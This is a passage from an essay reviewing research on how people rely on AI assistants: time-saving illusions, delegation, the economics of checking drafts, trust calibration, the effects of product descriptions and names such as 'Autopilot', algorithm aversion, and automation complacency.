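Suppose Ann finds a sum hard and would rate the effort as 4 alone and 3 with AI, while Ben would rate it as 2 alone and 1.5 with AI. If both can choose, Ann may well use the chatbot and Ben may not. Ann then reports an effort of 3 and Ben reports 2, so AI seems to make the work harder, although it would have made it easier for both. Random assignment removes this problem because it tends to put a similar mix of people like Ann and people like Ben in each group.

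The third study partly supports this reading. Participants who found its last two tasks difficult were more likely to have used AI on them, and those who were confident of their answers were less likely. But they gave these ratings after finishing, so their experience with the chatbot may have influenced the ratings. Yu and colleagues write that AI assistance can "backfire", and point out that people who chose AI in the third study also took 7 seconds longer. The same difference between choosers and non-choosers could explain that result. The second study is the better guide. It indicates that on short tasks an AI assistant saves effort but little or no time.

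*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by the same team, reports similar results, again with GPT-4o. The 401 people who made predictions expected AI to save 68.5 seconds. Among the 836 who did the tasks, times with and without AI did not differ overall, though AI saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks. They also rated their effort 0.61 points lower with AI. Yu and colleagues suggest that people think AI makes them faster because the work feels easier.

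One task in the companion paper shows how the time spent reading AI's answers can cancel out the time it saves. Participants were given a short logical argument and asked to build a similar one about a pot of water on a stove. They expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but it added almost two because GPT-4o tended to answer at length and in logical notation. One participant told it that this was getting "a bit abstruse" and asked for something simpler.

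The companion paper is related evidence but not independent confirmation, because it comes from the same team and used the same recruitment site, the same chatbot and many of the same tasks. The two papers do not appear to report the same data, since their samples differ in size and make-up, but the researchers do not report whether anyone took part in both. In the main paper's second study, 307 people both made predictions and did tasks.

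GPT-4o is an old model by now, but a faster one would have changed little, since the wait for an answer averaged about three seconds in the companion paper. Shorter answers would help more, as would a tool that already has the text open and needs no instructions. The bigger limitation is that the tasks were short. Fifty seconds of prompting matters a lot in a one-minute job but hardly at all in one that takes an afternoon. The participants also had little reason to care whether their answers were right, and Yu and colleagues removed wrong and careless answers before comparing times, so the results leave out most of the consequences of errors. However, the experienced programmers in METR's first trial misjudged their savings in the same way on jobs that took hours.

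### How one use leads to the next

In the third study by Yu and colleagues, a little practice with AI made the speedup illusion worse. The 592 participants first did two tasks with AI, did two tasks alone, or filled in a personality questionnaire. They all then did two easy tasks, with the choice of using AI. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone.

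People who had done two tasks alone went on to use AI about as often as the questionnaire group, who had only answered questions about their personality. People who had done two tasks with a chatbot went on to use AI more. This helps explain the difference, since working with a chatbot encouraged further use and working alone did not discourage it. The participants who had started with AI were also less inclined to agree that the later tasks were faster to do alone.

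The timer was hidden, so participants had only their own impression of how long each task took. If easier tasks feel faster, that impression will not correct the illusion and may strengthen it. Yu and colleagues see a risk that overestimating the benefit leads people to use AI more, which in turn increases the overestimate. Their data fit that idea, but inertia would produce much the same pattern. One participant, for example, chose AI for both tasks "because I was already using the chatbot". The study measured the effect within a single session, so it cannot show whether a habit lasts until the next day.

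### Misjudging one's own ability

Besides considering time, people need to know which tasks they are likely to get wrong, because those are the ones worth handing over. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019; published in a journal in 2022). They asked 449 people to sort 100 photographs into ten categories and paid them five cents for each correct answer. The AI was a Google image classifier that scores how likely each of its answers is to be right.

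People working alone classified 71.7% of the images correctly, and the AI alone classified 77.0%. When people could pass any image to the AI, they reached 74.0%, which was not reliably better than working alone and was worse than if they had passed all 100 images to the AI. The researchers then reversed the arrangement, using a person's answer whenever the AI's score for an image fell below 71.7%, the average human accuracy. Accuracy rose to 87.0%, close to the 89.9% that a perfect division of the images would have given.

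The AI and the people made different mistakes, so sharing the work could have helped a good deal. Fügener and colleagues considered three reasons why people missed this benefit: they might not know a good rule for delegating, want to use the AI, or know when they were likely to be wrong. A second experiment, with 453 people, separated these reasons. Participants rated how certain they were of each image on a scale from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. The researchers advised a second group to hand over every image they rated below 4, and automatically handed over those images for a third group.

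Participants who heard the rule delegated 34% of images, compared with 13% in the group without advice, so they were willing to use the AI. Accuracy rose much less, from 74.8% to 76.7% with advice and to 77.5% when delegation was automatic. Even when a sensible rule was always followed, people working with the AI were only as accurate as the AI alone.

That leaves misjudged ability as the most likely cause. When people in the group without advice kept an image, they were more often right if they felt certain: 87% of the time at a certainty rating of 4, compared with 43% at a rating of 1. But among the harder images, which fewer than 70% of people could classify, average certainty was almost unrelated to how hard the image was. People delegated the images that felt hard, which were often the wrong ones to delegate. In a later experiment with 289 people, showing the correct answer after every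 image made no noticeable difference to how much they delegated or how accurate they were.

This is consistent with the finding that people predict their own times well and the AI's times badly, because knowing how long a task takes you is different from knowing whether you did it correctly. Most people have a fair idea how long it takes them to write a thank-you note, but someone who mistakes one breed of terrier for another usually doesn't realize it.

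The 87% deserves some caution because Fügener and colleagues calculated it afterwards, by combining the AI's scores with answers from people who had classified all 100 images. Nobody classified only the hard images, which might have made people less attentive. The result also depends on the AI's scores being a good guide to its accuracy, as they were for this classifier. It is harder for users to judge when a language model is right if it writes false sentences as fluently as true ones.

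### Does checking cancel the saving?

If neither the text nor the user's own judgement reliably reveals an error, it is tempting to conclude that these tools cannot save work at all. The argument runs like this:

1. Any output may be wrong, and a reader cannot tell from the look of it which output is.
2. The user must therefore check everything or let some of it through unchecked.
3. Checking an output properly takes about as long as doing the task.
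4. Letting output through unchecked is unsafe.

By this argument, the tool either saves no work or is unsafe. The first premise is a sound warning that output can look right without being right. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), which concerns scientific papers, distinguishes the plausibility that generation produces from the reliability that a checker has to establish. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) adds that checking takes time even when the result is correct.

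The third premise is true of only some tasks. Finding a restaurant that is open on Monday, takes dogs and seats twelve may take half an hour, but one phone call will confirm a suggestion. Fully checking the office worker's summary, however, means reading the 60 pages. As *Managing Verification Debt* notes, how long checking takes also depends on the checker's expertise and the consequences of a wrong answer.

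In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe the company's benchmark of longer professional tasks from 44 occupations, based on real work by experienced professionals. On 220 of these tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do the work, while reviewing a finished piece took 109 minutes, about a quarter as long.

GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, finished a task in about four and a half minutes, roughly 90 times as fast as an expert. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what remains of this if an expert reviews every draft and redoes the task whenever the draft is not good enough. They counted a draft as good enough if graders preferred it to a human expert's work, which happened 39% of the time. The average is then

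4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as working alone, a saving of about 44 minutes. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the figure is 1.39. With GPT-4o, whose work graders preferred only 12.5% of the time, the expert would lose an hour.

Most of those 360 minutes are spent redoing work, and only 109 checking it. Assuming that experts completely redo every faulty draft is also harsh. Other experts most often judged GPT-5's losing drafts acceptable but weaker than the human version, and few people would redo an acceptable draft from scratch. Lijo recalculates the figure assuming instead that faulty drafts take no time to fix, and finds that experts would be 3.6 times as fast. The actual figure for GPT-5 was presumably between 1.1 and 3.6. Newer models' drafts should need less repair. If experts accepted 80% of them,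 they would be about twice as fast by the original calculation. But even with a perfect, instant model, they could be at most 3.7 times as fast if they spent 109 minutes on every review.

So checking everything reduces the saving but doesn't eliminate it, at least for this sort of work. The 109 minutes is how long graders took to judge the work, and a professional may take more or less time to check a draft she means to use. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the time firms already spend reviewing human work, which counts in the tool's favour, and the damage from catastrophic mistakes, which counts against it.

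### When a check is worth making

The fourth premise, that unchecked output is unsafe, treats all errors alike. A wrong word in a note to a colleague costs almost nothing, and a wrong dose in a patient's record may kill someone. People already check their own work and each other's selectively, and they can treat a tool's output the same way. A check pays when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss > cost of the check

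Suppose that 5% of outputs contain an error, that a check catches 80% of errors, and that an error that slips through takes up 120 more minutes than fixing it on the spot would. Checking an output then saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 120 = 4.8 minutes on average, so it is worth doing only if the check takes less time than that.

| Error rate | Loss | Benefit of checking | 3-minute check | 10-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
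| 5% | 120 minutes | 4.8 minutes | Pays | Does not pay |
| 1% | 120 minutes | about 1 minute | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| 5% | 2,000 minutes | 80 minutes | Pays | Pays |
| 1% | 2,000 minutes | 16 minutes | Pays | Pays |

If an error loses 2,000 minutes, or about four working days, checking the more accurate tool saves time even though the check is slow. A tool that is wrong once in a hundred times may therefore need more checking than one that is wrong once in twenty, if people use the more accurate one for more serious work.

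Whether to check and whether to use the tool at all are separate decisions. Take the first row of the table, and suppose that prompting, waiting and reading take 5 minutes in all and that fixing an error takes 10. With the 3-minute check, the average cost of using the tool is 5 minutes, plus 3 for the check, plus half a minute for repairs, plus 1.2 minutes for the errors that the check misses, or 9.7 minutes. That is a good bargain for a task that would take 20 minutes by hand and a bad one for a task that would take 8. (A fuller sum would also count the errors people make when they work alone.)

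The office worker only needs to check the statements she will have to defend in the meeting. She knows which ones these are, and she can look up the cost figures in the report in a few minutes. This works less well for things the summary leaves out. If the assistant has dropped a warning about a supplier, checking the remaining sentences will almost certainly not reveal the omission, however long she spends on them.

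She could be even more selective if the tool showed where it was likely to be wrong. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on the use of AI in regulated firms, reports that when a tool gives no sign of its confidence, reviewers have no safe basis for skipping any of its output. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, they could skip about half and, in 17 of 20 configurations, still keep errors within the set limit. This is one of several designs that reduce the work of checking.

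The formula also shows why people may check too little even if they calculate correctly. If the sender loses only 10 of the 120 minutes and a colleague loses the rest, the three-minute check is worth 0.4 minutes to her and 4.8 to the firm, so she has no selfish reason to do it.

How much to check is a harder question than whether to check at all, since a longer look usually finds more. Lijo borrows a model from the theory of searching for lost objects, in which the chance of finding an error rises quickly at first and then levels off. If *k* is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below

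*k* ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing a caught one)

In Lijo's example, it takes 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it, and 600 to deal with it if it gets through. Checking therefore saves time only when more than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty, which is 5 ÷ (600 − 10). By the same model, a careful worker should spend about 9 minutes checking a draft when 5% of drafts are faulty, and less than a minute when 1% are.

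A better tool does not at first lead to better work. As the error rate falls, the worker sensibly checks less, and the share of finished work containing an error stays at 0.85%. She gets faster, but the quality of her work improves only once the tool is good enough to leave unchecked. Making checking easier does improve quality, because it lowers the threshold. The exact result assumes an idealised search that never runs out of places to look, and it does not hold for a short document in which someone can verify every line.

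Misjudging the error rate wastes time, and overestimating a tool's accuracy wastes more than underestimating it. In the same example, a worker who thinks a very unreliable tool is ten times as accurate as it is spends about 12 minutes less on each task, but loses 33 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. A worker who thinks it is ten times less accurate than it is wastes only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested the first case on AI models that were reviewing other models' drafts. When 30% of drafts were faulty but the instructions put the rate at 3%, most of the reviewers checked nothing, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when the instructions were accurate. The AI reviewers did the sums in their instructions, which a tired person may not do, so this tests the model's logic and is little evidence of how people behave.

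In an older study, Dell'Acqua and colleagues deliberately gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. Lijo calculates that the time saved was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to find and correct, which is not much time for advice that a client has paid for.

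All these calculations depend on the tool's error rate, which users seldom know. They can estimate it by checking everything for a while and counting the mistakes, but that takes longer than most people would guess. To be 95% confident that a tool's error rate is below the 0.85% in Lijo's example, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. At the same confidence level, an office worker who has checked a dozen summaries and found no errors cannot rule out that one in five is wrong.

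## What trust in a tool rests on

People decide how far to rely on a tool by how much they trust it, since almost nobody checks 352 drafts first. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely. How well it does so depends on what the trust is based on.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the information behind trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the tool does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how the tool works and whether that method suits the job. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether they intended the present use. The office worker might trust a summary because the last ten were accurate, because she knows that the assistant works through the whole report, or because the company sells it for summarising reports.

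Trust lasts better when it rests on several of these grounds instead of one. If a user knows only that ten summaries were good, one bad summary removes much of her reason to trust the next. If she also knows that long tables cause errors, she can attribute the bad summary to a table and keep using the assistant for prose.

Trust between people often starts with predictable behaviour and grows into something like faith. With machines, the order can be reversed. Lee and See describe operators who had read what a piece of automation was for and strongly trusted its purpose before they had much experience of how it behaved. A new user of an AI assistant is in a similar position, since she reads the company's account of its purpose before she has seen how it performs.

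She probably knows little about process. The 20 Copilot users whom Seymour and colleagues observed had conflicting theories about it. Some wrote long prompts because they thought detailed requests produced detailed answers, while others kept them short because they thought Copilot missed details in long ones. They had picked up these ideas by trial and error, from friends and on social media. None mentioned guidance from the company.

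### Analysis, analogy and feeling

According to Lee and See, people turn such information into trust in three ways. One is analysis, in which someone weighs the evidence and estimates what they will gain or lose by relying on the tool. The calculations about when to check a draft are an example. Lee and See doubt that people do this often, because it takes time and attention they rarely have.

Trusting a tool by analogy is easier. People put the tool in a familiar category and trust it as they trust other members of that category, much as they trust an engineer they have never met because engineers are trained. Participants in Seymour and colleagues' study judged Copilot partly by what they already believed about other chatbots and internet search. Reputation works similarly. In one experiment, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated the number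 of false alarms cancelled the effect.

The third way people come to trust a tool is through feeling, which Lee and See consider the most powerful. In their model, feelings about a tool affect a person's reasoning more than the reasoning affects the feelings. Part of the evidence comes from a gambling experiment in which healthy people began to avoid risky choices, and showed a stress response in their skin, before they could identify those choices as risky. Patients with damage to part of the brain's frontal lobes could still reason but lacked this response, and they did much worse. These results come from gambling and may not extend to software. A closer case is a boiler operator who felt uneasy when computers separated him from the sounds, smells and colours he had used to judge the fire.

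An AI assistant produces polite, tidy text whether or not the answer is right, so a user's feelings about it may depend more on how its answers read than on how accurate they are.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe how well trust matches a tool's capabilities in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. A worker's trust is poorly calibrated if they believe an assistant gets 99 out of 100 figures right when it actually gets 90 right.

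Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of a tool's ability. Suppose an assistant handles 98% of short memos correctly and 70% of long tables, and a worker's confidence in it is 85% for memos and 83% for tables. If she gives it equal numbers of each, her average confidence and its average accuracy are both 84%. She appears well calibrated, but her trust hardly helps her decide which outputs to check.

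Trust has specificity when it applies to the right function at the right time. A worker's trust lacks functional specificity if she trusts an assistant to add up her expenses because it writes good emails. It lacks temporal specificity if she still judges the assistant by the old model's record after the company replaces the underlying model. If the new model is better, she will trust it too little.

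Operators in older experiments showed good functional specificity in their trust. When one automatic controller developed a fault, they did not lose trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But those were separate devices, whereas an AI assistant usually offers one text box for everything. Research reviewed by Seymour and colleagues found that people tend to see an AI agent as a single intelligence, even when the evidence suggests otherwise. People also tend to decide that a language model either can or cannot do something, which doesn't account for tasks that it gets right most of the time.

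### Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

Some philosophers would object to speaking of trust in a tool. Annette Baier's essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. To trust people, in Baier's sense, is to rely on their goodwill, which gives them the chance to betray you.

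The objection to trusting machines is that they have no goodwill, so their failures cannot be betrayals. On this view, people can rely on a machine, as Kant's neighbours relied on his walks to tell the time, but they cannot trust it.

Lee and See agree that automation lacks intentions and that loyalty and benevolence are central to trust between people. But they reply that designers have intentions and build them into the machine, and that people increasingly attribute motives to machines as these become more sophisticated and begin to talk. The second point explains people's behaviour but does not answer Baier, because those people may be mistaken. The first is stronger, but it implies that the user is trusting the designers rather than the machine. If a firm sells an assistant for summarising accounts while knowing that it invents figures, a customer can reasonably feel betrayed by the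 firm rather than by the assistant.

An experiment that Lee and See describe gives some support to both sides. Participants ran a pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump to an automatic controller, which in some cases they believed was another person. When they believed this, their decisions depended partly on how trustworthy they thought they seemed to that person. This made no difference when they knew they were dealing with a machine. But in both cases their trust fell quickly when the controller ran the pump badly.

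The dispute is largely about which attitude should be called trust. Experiments on automation measure the expectation of someone who has something to lose, and that expectation can be accurate or inaccurate whether or not Baier would call it trust. But a tool does not deserve trust just because many people depend on it, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a paper on how users scrutinise chatbot answers, notes that reviews of the concept of trust warn against this inference.

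Even an accurate view of the tool may not lead to a good decision. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, propose that people weigh their view of the tool against the risk they see in doing without it. A driver may know that her navigation system is out of date and still follow it into a traffic jam because she underrates her own knowledge of the roads. People can also overrate themselves. Lee and See cite a study in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

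### The confidence gap

When a person answers hesitantly, it is often a sign of doubt. Language models write fluently, so their readers don't get that cue. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters by comparing readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence.

A model's confidence here is an internal probability that users do not normally see. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". They then showed people the question and the model's answer with an explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The first experiment had 122 participants and used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version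 of GPT-4o, all now old.

One measure was calibration error. The researchers grouped answers by confidence and calculated

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

For example, suppose readers give half the answers a 90% chance of being right and 60% of those are right, and they give the other half a 60% chance and 50% are right. The calibration error is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10, or 20 percentage points. For all three models, readers' calibration error was much larger than the model's. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

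The other measure, which corresponds roughly to Lee and See's resolution, is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would give 50%.

| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 59% |

The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, and most of it failed to reach the reader.

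In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers did respond sensibly when the text expressed doubt, which designers can use.

The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Someone used to a more accurate chatbot could give a reasonable estimate and still appear overconfident. This weakens the calibration result, but it matters less for the comparison of right and wrong answers, because adding the same amount to every rating would not change their order.

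Most participants also knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Experts might have done better, but people often consult an assistant because they are not experts.

### Errors on easy and hard tasks

The other difficulty is that language models have uneven abilities. An AI assistant that can solve a hard problem may fail at an easy one, which people would not expect of a colleague. Its reliability may also differ greatly between requests that look alike, such as summarising a report's argument and summarising its tables.

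Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more than errors on hard ones. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written requests. Each participant saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The price was random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it. Since the bid did not set the price, people had no reason to bid less than they thought the chance was worth.

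The table compares the average bids with what a chance at the prize would be worth if the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had seen.

| Failures seen in ten | Average bid | Value at that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

More errors reduced use, as expected, but the value fell by 20 cents while bids fell by only 6. That looks like poor resolution, though part of the gap has more innocent explanations. Participants had to write their own requests and may have doubted their ability to do so. Ten attempts are also a small sample, so it was reasonable for them to give some weight to what they already believed about AI.

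Average bids did not differ significantly whether the tool failed on easy or hard diagrams (23 and 25 cents). Participants' general opinion of AI's usefulness fell somewhat more after errors on easy diagrams, so their attitude may have shifted without a matching change in behaviour.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an uneven tool if they can see where it fails. For example, people aren't confused by a calculator that is superhuman at arithmetic but useless at conversation. In the experiment, the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, which made the pattern of errors easy to notice. Someone who asks an assistant for an email, a summary and a budget in one morning sees no such order, so the result is weak evidence that people cope well with unevenness in everyday use.

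### What a description does to expectations

Users encounter a tool's description before they use the tool. Several experiments have tested the effect of a description alone by using systems that did nothing.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to solve word puzzles. In the second of two experiments, 75 participants attempted 40 puzzles without help and 40 while an AI supposedly read their heart rate and expression through a webcam and adjusted the difficulty to suit them. There was no AI, and the puzzles were equally hard. Participants expected to solve about 24 puzzles with the AI and 21 without it. Afterwards they still thought they had done better with the AI, although they had solved 61% of the puzzles both with and without it.

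Participants did not report a lower workload with the imaginary AI. They scored 71.8 on the NASA-TLX with it and 66.8 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The first experiment, with 255 people, also found no effect on workload. It found the same rise in expectations only for a simpler system that supposedly responded to people's mistakes, not for the webcam system, so the size of the placebo effect seems to depend on the setting.

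A later experiment came closer to testing an advertisement. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) had 64 people identify letters that flashed on a screen. They told one group that an AI adjusted the pace and had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. They told the other group that the AI was unreliable and risky, and had worsened performance and raised stress. Everyone did the task both with the AI supposedly on and with it supposedly off, but again there was no AI.

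Both groups expected to do better with the AI on. They did respond slightly faster with it on, in 604 milliseconds rather than 611, and were right 90.1% of the time rather than 89.4%. NASA-TLX workload scores did not change, whichever description people had read. The group with the favourable description agreed more that the AI had made the task easier (4.2 against 3.4 on a seven-point scale), but 4 was the neutral answer, and this was one of many comparisons.

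People may not have taken in the negative description, so Kloft and colleagues tested this possibility online with another 90 people, all of whom read it. About half had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. They no longer expected to get more answers right with the AI, but they still expected to be faster and to do better overall.

Descriptions can have more effect on beliefs about a tool's motives. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) told some people that a mental-health chatbot cared about their wellbeing, some that the same chatbot had no motives, and some that it would try to deceive them. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people talked to the chatbot for about half an hour. Of those told that it cared, 88% believed it, compared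 with 79% for the neutral description and 44% for the hostile one.

People who had heard that the chatbot cared also rated its advice more highly. Their conversations became more positive over time because they wrote more warmly and the chatbot matched their tone. A description can therefore change what a language model produces as well as how people judge it. The effect was stronger with a chatbot based on GPT-3 than with a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

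In both Kloft's and Pataranutaporn's experiments, people resisted an unfavourable description more than a favourable one. If this holds for office tools, a brief disclaimer about possible mistakes will not undo the effect of extensive promises. However, the experiments were short, and a warning that a chatbot is malicious is harder to believe than a warning that it sometimes gets figures wrong.

### "Autopilot" and other names

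Evidence about product names comes from research on car systems that steer and control speed continuously but still need a driver to supervise them. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reports a telephone survey that asked 2,005 US drivers what would be safe to do while using systems with five different names. Digital Trends reported that 48% thought it would be fine to take both hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", Tesla's name for its system. The next highest figure was 33%, for "ProPilot Assist". The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which published the research, reported in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* that 6% thought a nap would be acceptable with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

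Tesla objected that the survey did not represent Tesla owners. That is a fair point about how owners behave, since they have experience with the system and most respondents did not, but it matters less for what the name suggests to a newcomer. A better objection is that Autopilot was already famous, so people may have been responding to what they had heard about Tesla as well as to the word. AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion* describes another poll, in which 40% of 1,003 drivers expected systems with names like Autopilot or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. Evidently, including "Assist" in a name is not enough to prevent the misunderstanding.

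Using invented names avoids the influence of what people already know about famous ones. The AAA Foundation (2020), the research arm of a US motoring organisation, gave 90 people brief training and then had them drive a car with one of these systems. Half were told it was called "AutonoDrive", and their training emphasised its abilities and convenience. The rest were told it was called "DriveAssist", and their training emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. After the drive, 42% of the first group thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the second, according to the car dealer RK Motors' *Words matter*. Because the name and the training changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. AAA attributes the differences in understanding to "tone and emphasis".

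None of these studies tests how workload claims themselves affect users. A direct test would give two groups the same working assistant, promise only one group that it saves time and effort, and measure how much each group delegated and checked. Kloft and colleagues came nearest, but their system did no work that users could delegate or check. The advertising decision on Copilot concerned the evidence for Microsoft's claims, not their effect on users.

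Any single advertisement may have only a small effect. Participants in Yu and colleagues' study overestimated how much time a chatbot would save, although the researchers showed them no advertisement. Kloft's participants expected an AI to help them even after reading that it was harmful. People's general beliefs about AI may matter more than one product's web page, although years of such pages have presumably contributed to those beliefs.

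### How trust changes after an error

Experience should correct a false expectation, and to some extent it does. In the studies of industrial automation that Lee and See review, a fault lowered trust over a period of time instead of all at once, and trust also took time to recover after a repair. A simple equation describes this pattern:

rate of change in trust = (trust that the tool's present behaviour supports − current trust) ÷ time constant

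The time constant measures how slowly a person adjusts. Suppose a worker's trust in a tool is 80 out of 100, and an update makes the tool worse, so that it now deserves only 40. If she closes half the gap each week, her trust will be 60 after one week, 50 after two and 45 after three, and she will trust the tool too much throughout. In one line of experiments, models of this type accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on automation.

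Trust depends on the kind of fault as well as its size. A small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one, because operators could learn to allow for the constant fault. For example, an assistant that occasionally changes a date is much harder to work with than one that always writes dates in the American order. Automation that began badly also earned less trust than its later reliability deserved, partly because people stop using a tool they distrust and so never see it improve.

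In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave the name "algorithm aversion" to people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Their participants could earn money by betting on forecasts made by a statistical model or by a person. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. They seemed less forgiving of an algorithm's errors than of a person's.

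Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite effect, which they called "algorithm appreciation". They asked people to estimate things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then offered advice and let them revise their answers. People moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought the same advice came from other people. The preference weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own.

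The two findings are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Dietvorst's showed aversion after watching one err. People may well begin with a high opinion of algorithms and then react sharply when one falls short. Lee and See had already noted that people who expect automation to be perfect may abandon it when they find that it is not.

It is less clear that people react so sharply to language models. In the diagram experiment, seeing five failures in ten instead of one in ten reduced the average bid by less than a quarter. Anthis and colleagues did not include a human helper for comparison, so they cannot tell whether participants would have been more forgiving of a person. They also point out that most earlier research used tools that gave a single recommendation, such as whether a product was defective. A user can correct an assistant's draft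 or ask for another, which may make an error seem less final.

Users may not blame the assistant when it fails. When Copilot failed to find what they wanted, the students in Seymour and colleagues' study often blamed themselves for not having written a better prompt. Someone who thinks this way can see many failures and keep the same opinion of the tool. It is unclear whether an accountant with a deadline would react the same way.

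People can react in these ways only if they notice the error. They can spot a badly drawn diagram at once and a bad forecast when the result comes in, but they may never notice a wrong figure in a fluent summary. Lee and See observe that people may monitor automation less often once they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

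## Complacency: failing to watch

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found that most definitions of complacency have three parts: a person monitors an automated process, monitors it less than some standard requires, and as a result misses a fault or notices it late. So a person who trusts a tool and seldom checks it is not necessarily complacent. A night guard who watches a film instead of his screens meets only the first two parts if nobody breaks in.

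The second part causes most of the arguments, because somebody has to decide how much watching is enough.

### Three tasks at once

The best-known experiment on complacency is by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Volunteers who were not pilots did three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. They kept a drifting marker on target with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and monitored a set of engine gauges. An automatic system corrected most gauge malfunctions. When it failed to correct one, the volunteer had to notice and press a key.

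There were 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes. The automatic system dealt with 14 of them at its better setting and nine at its worse setting. The setting never changed for some volunteers and switched every ten minutes for others.

Volunteers whose automation had constant reliability caught 33% of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability caught 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the reliability varied.

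The failures were therefore easy enough to see. The volunteers also had no reason to think the automation was perfect, since it failed twice every ten minutes even at the better setting. They missed failures when the automation behaved steadily and they had other things to do.

Real automation usually fails much less often than that, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) repeated the exercise with one automation failure in half an hour. People doing all three tasks were worse at spotting it than people who had been handling the gauges themselves, and caught it less often in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. People who had only the gauges to watch did equally well early and late. A third group, who did a simple, dull watching task, also got worse with time, so boredom or tiredness can reduce monitoring even when there is no other work.

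### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey attribute these results to how people divided their attention. The joystick and the fuel pumps needed constant action, whereas the gauges usually needed none, so people shifted their attention to the tasks that would go worse without it. The review found the same pattern in experts and beginners, and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

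Studies of eye movements support this account. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave air traffic controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid failed, the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less than those who caught it. But looking at a display is not enough to ensure good monitoring. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, where participants could hardly avoid seeing them, and participants still monitored them poorly when the gauges were automated.

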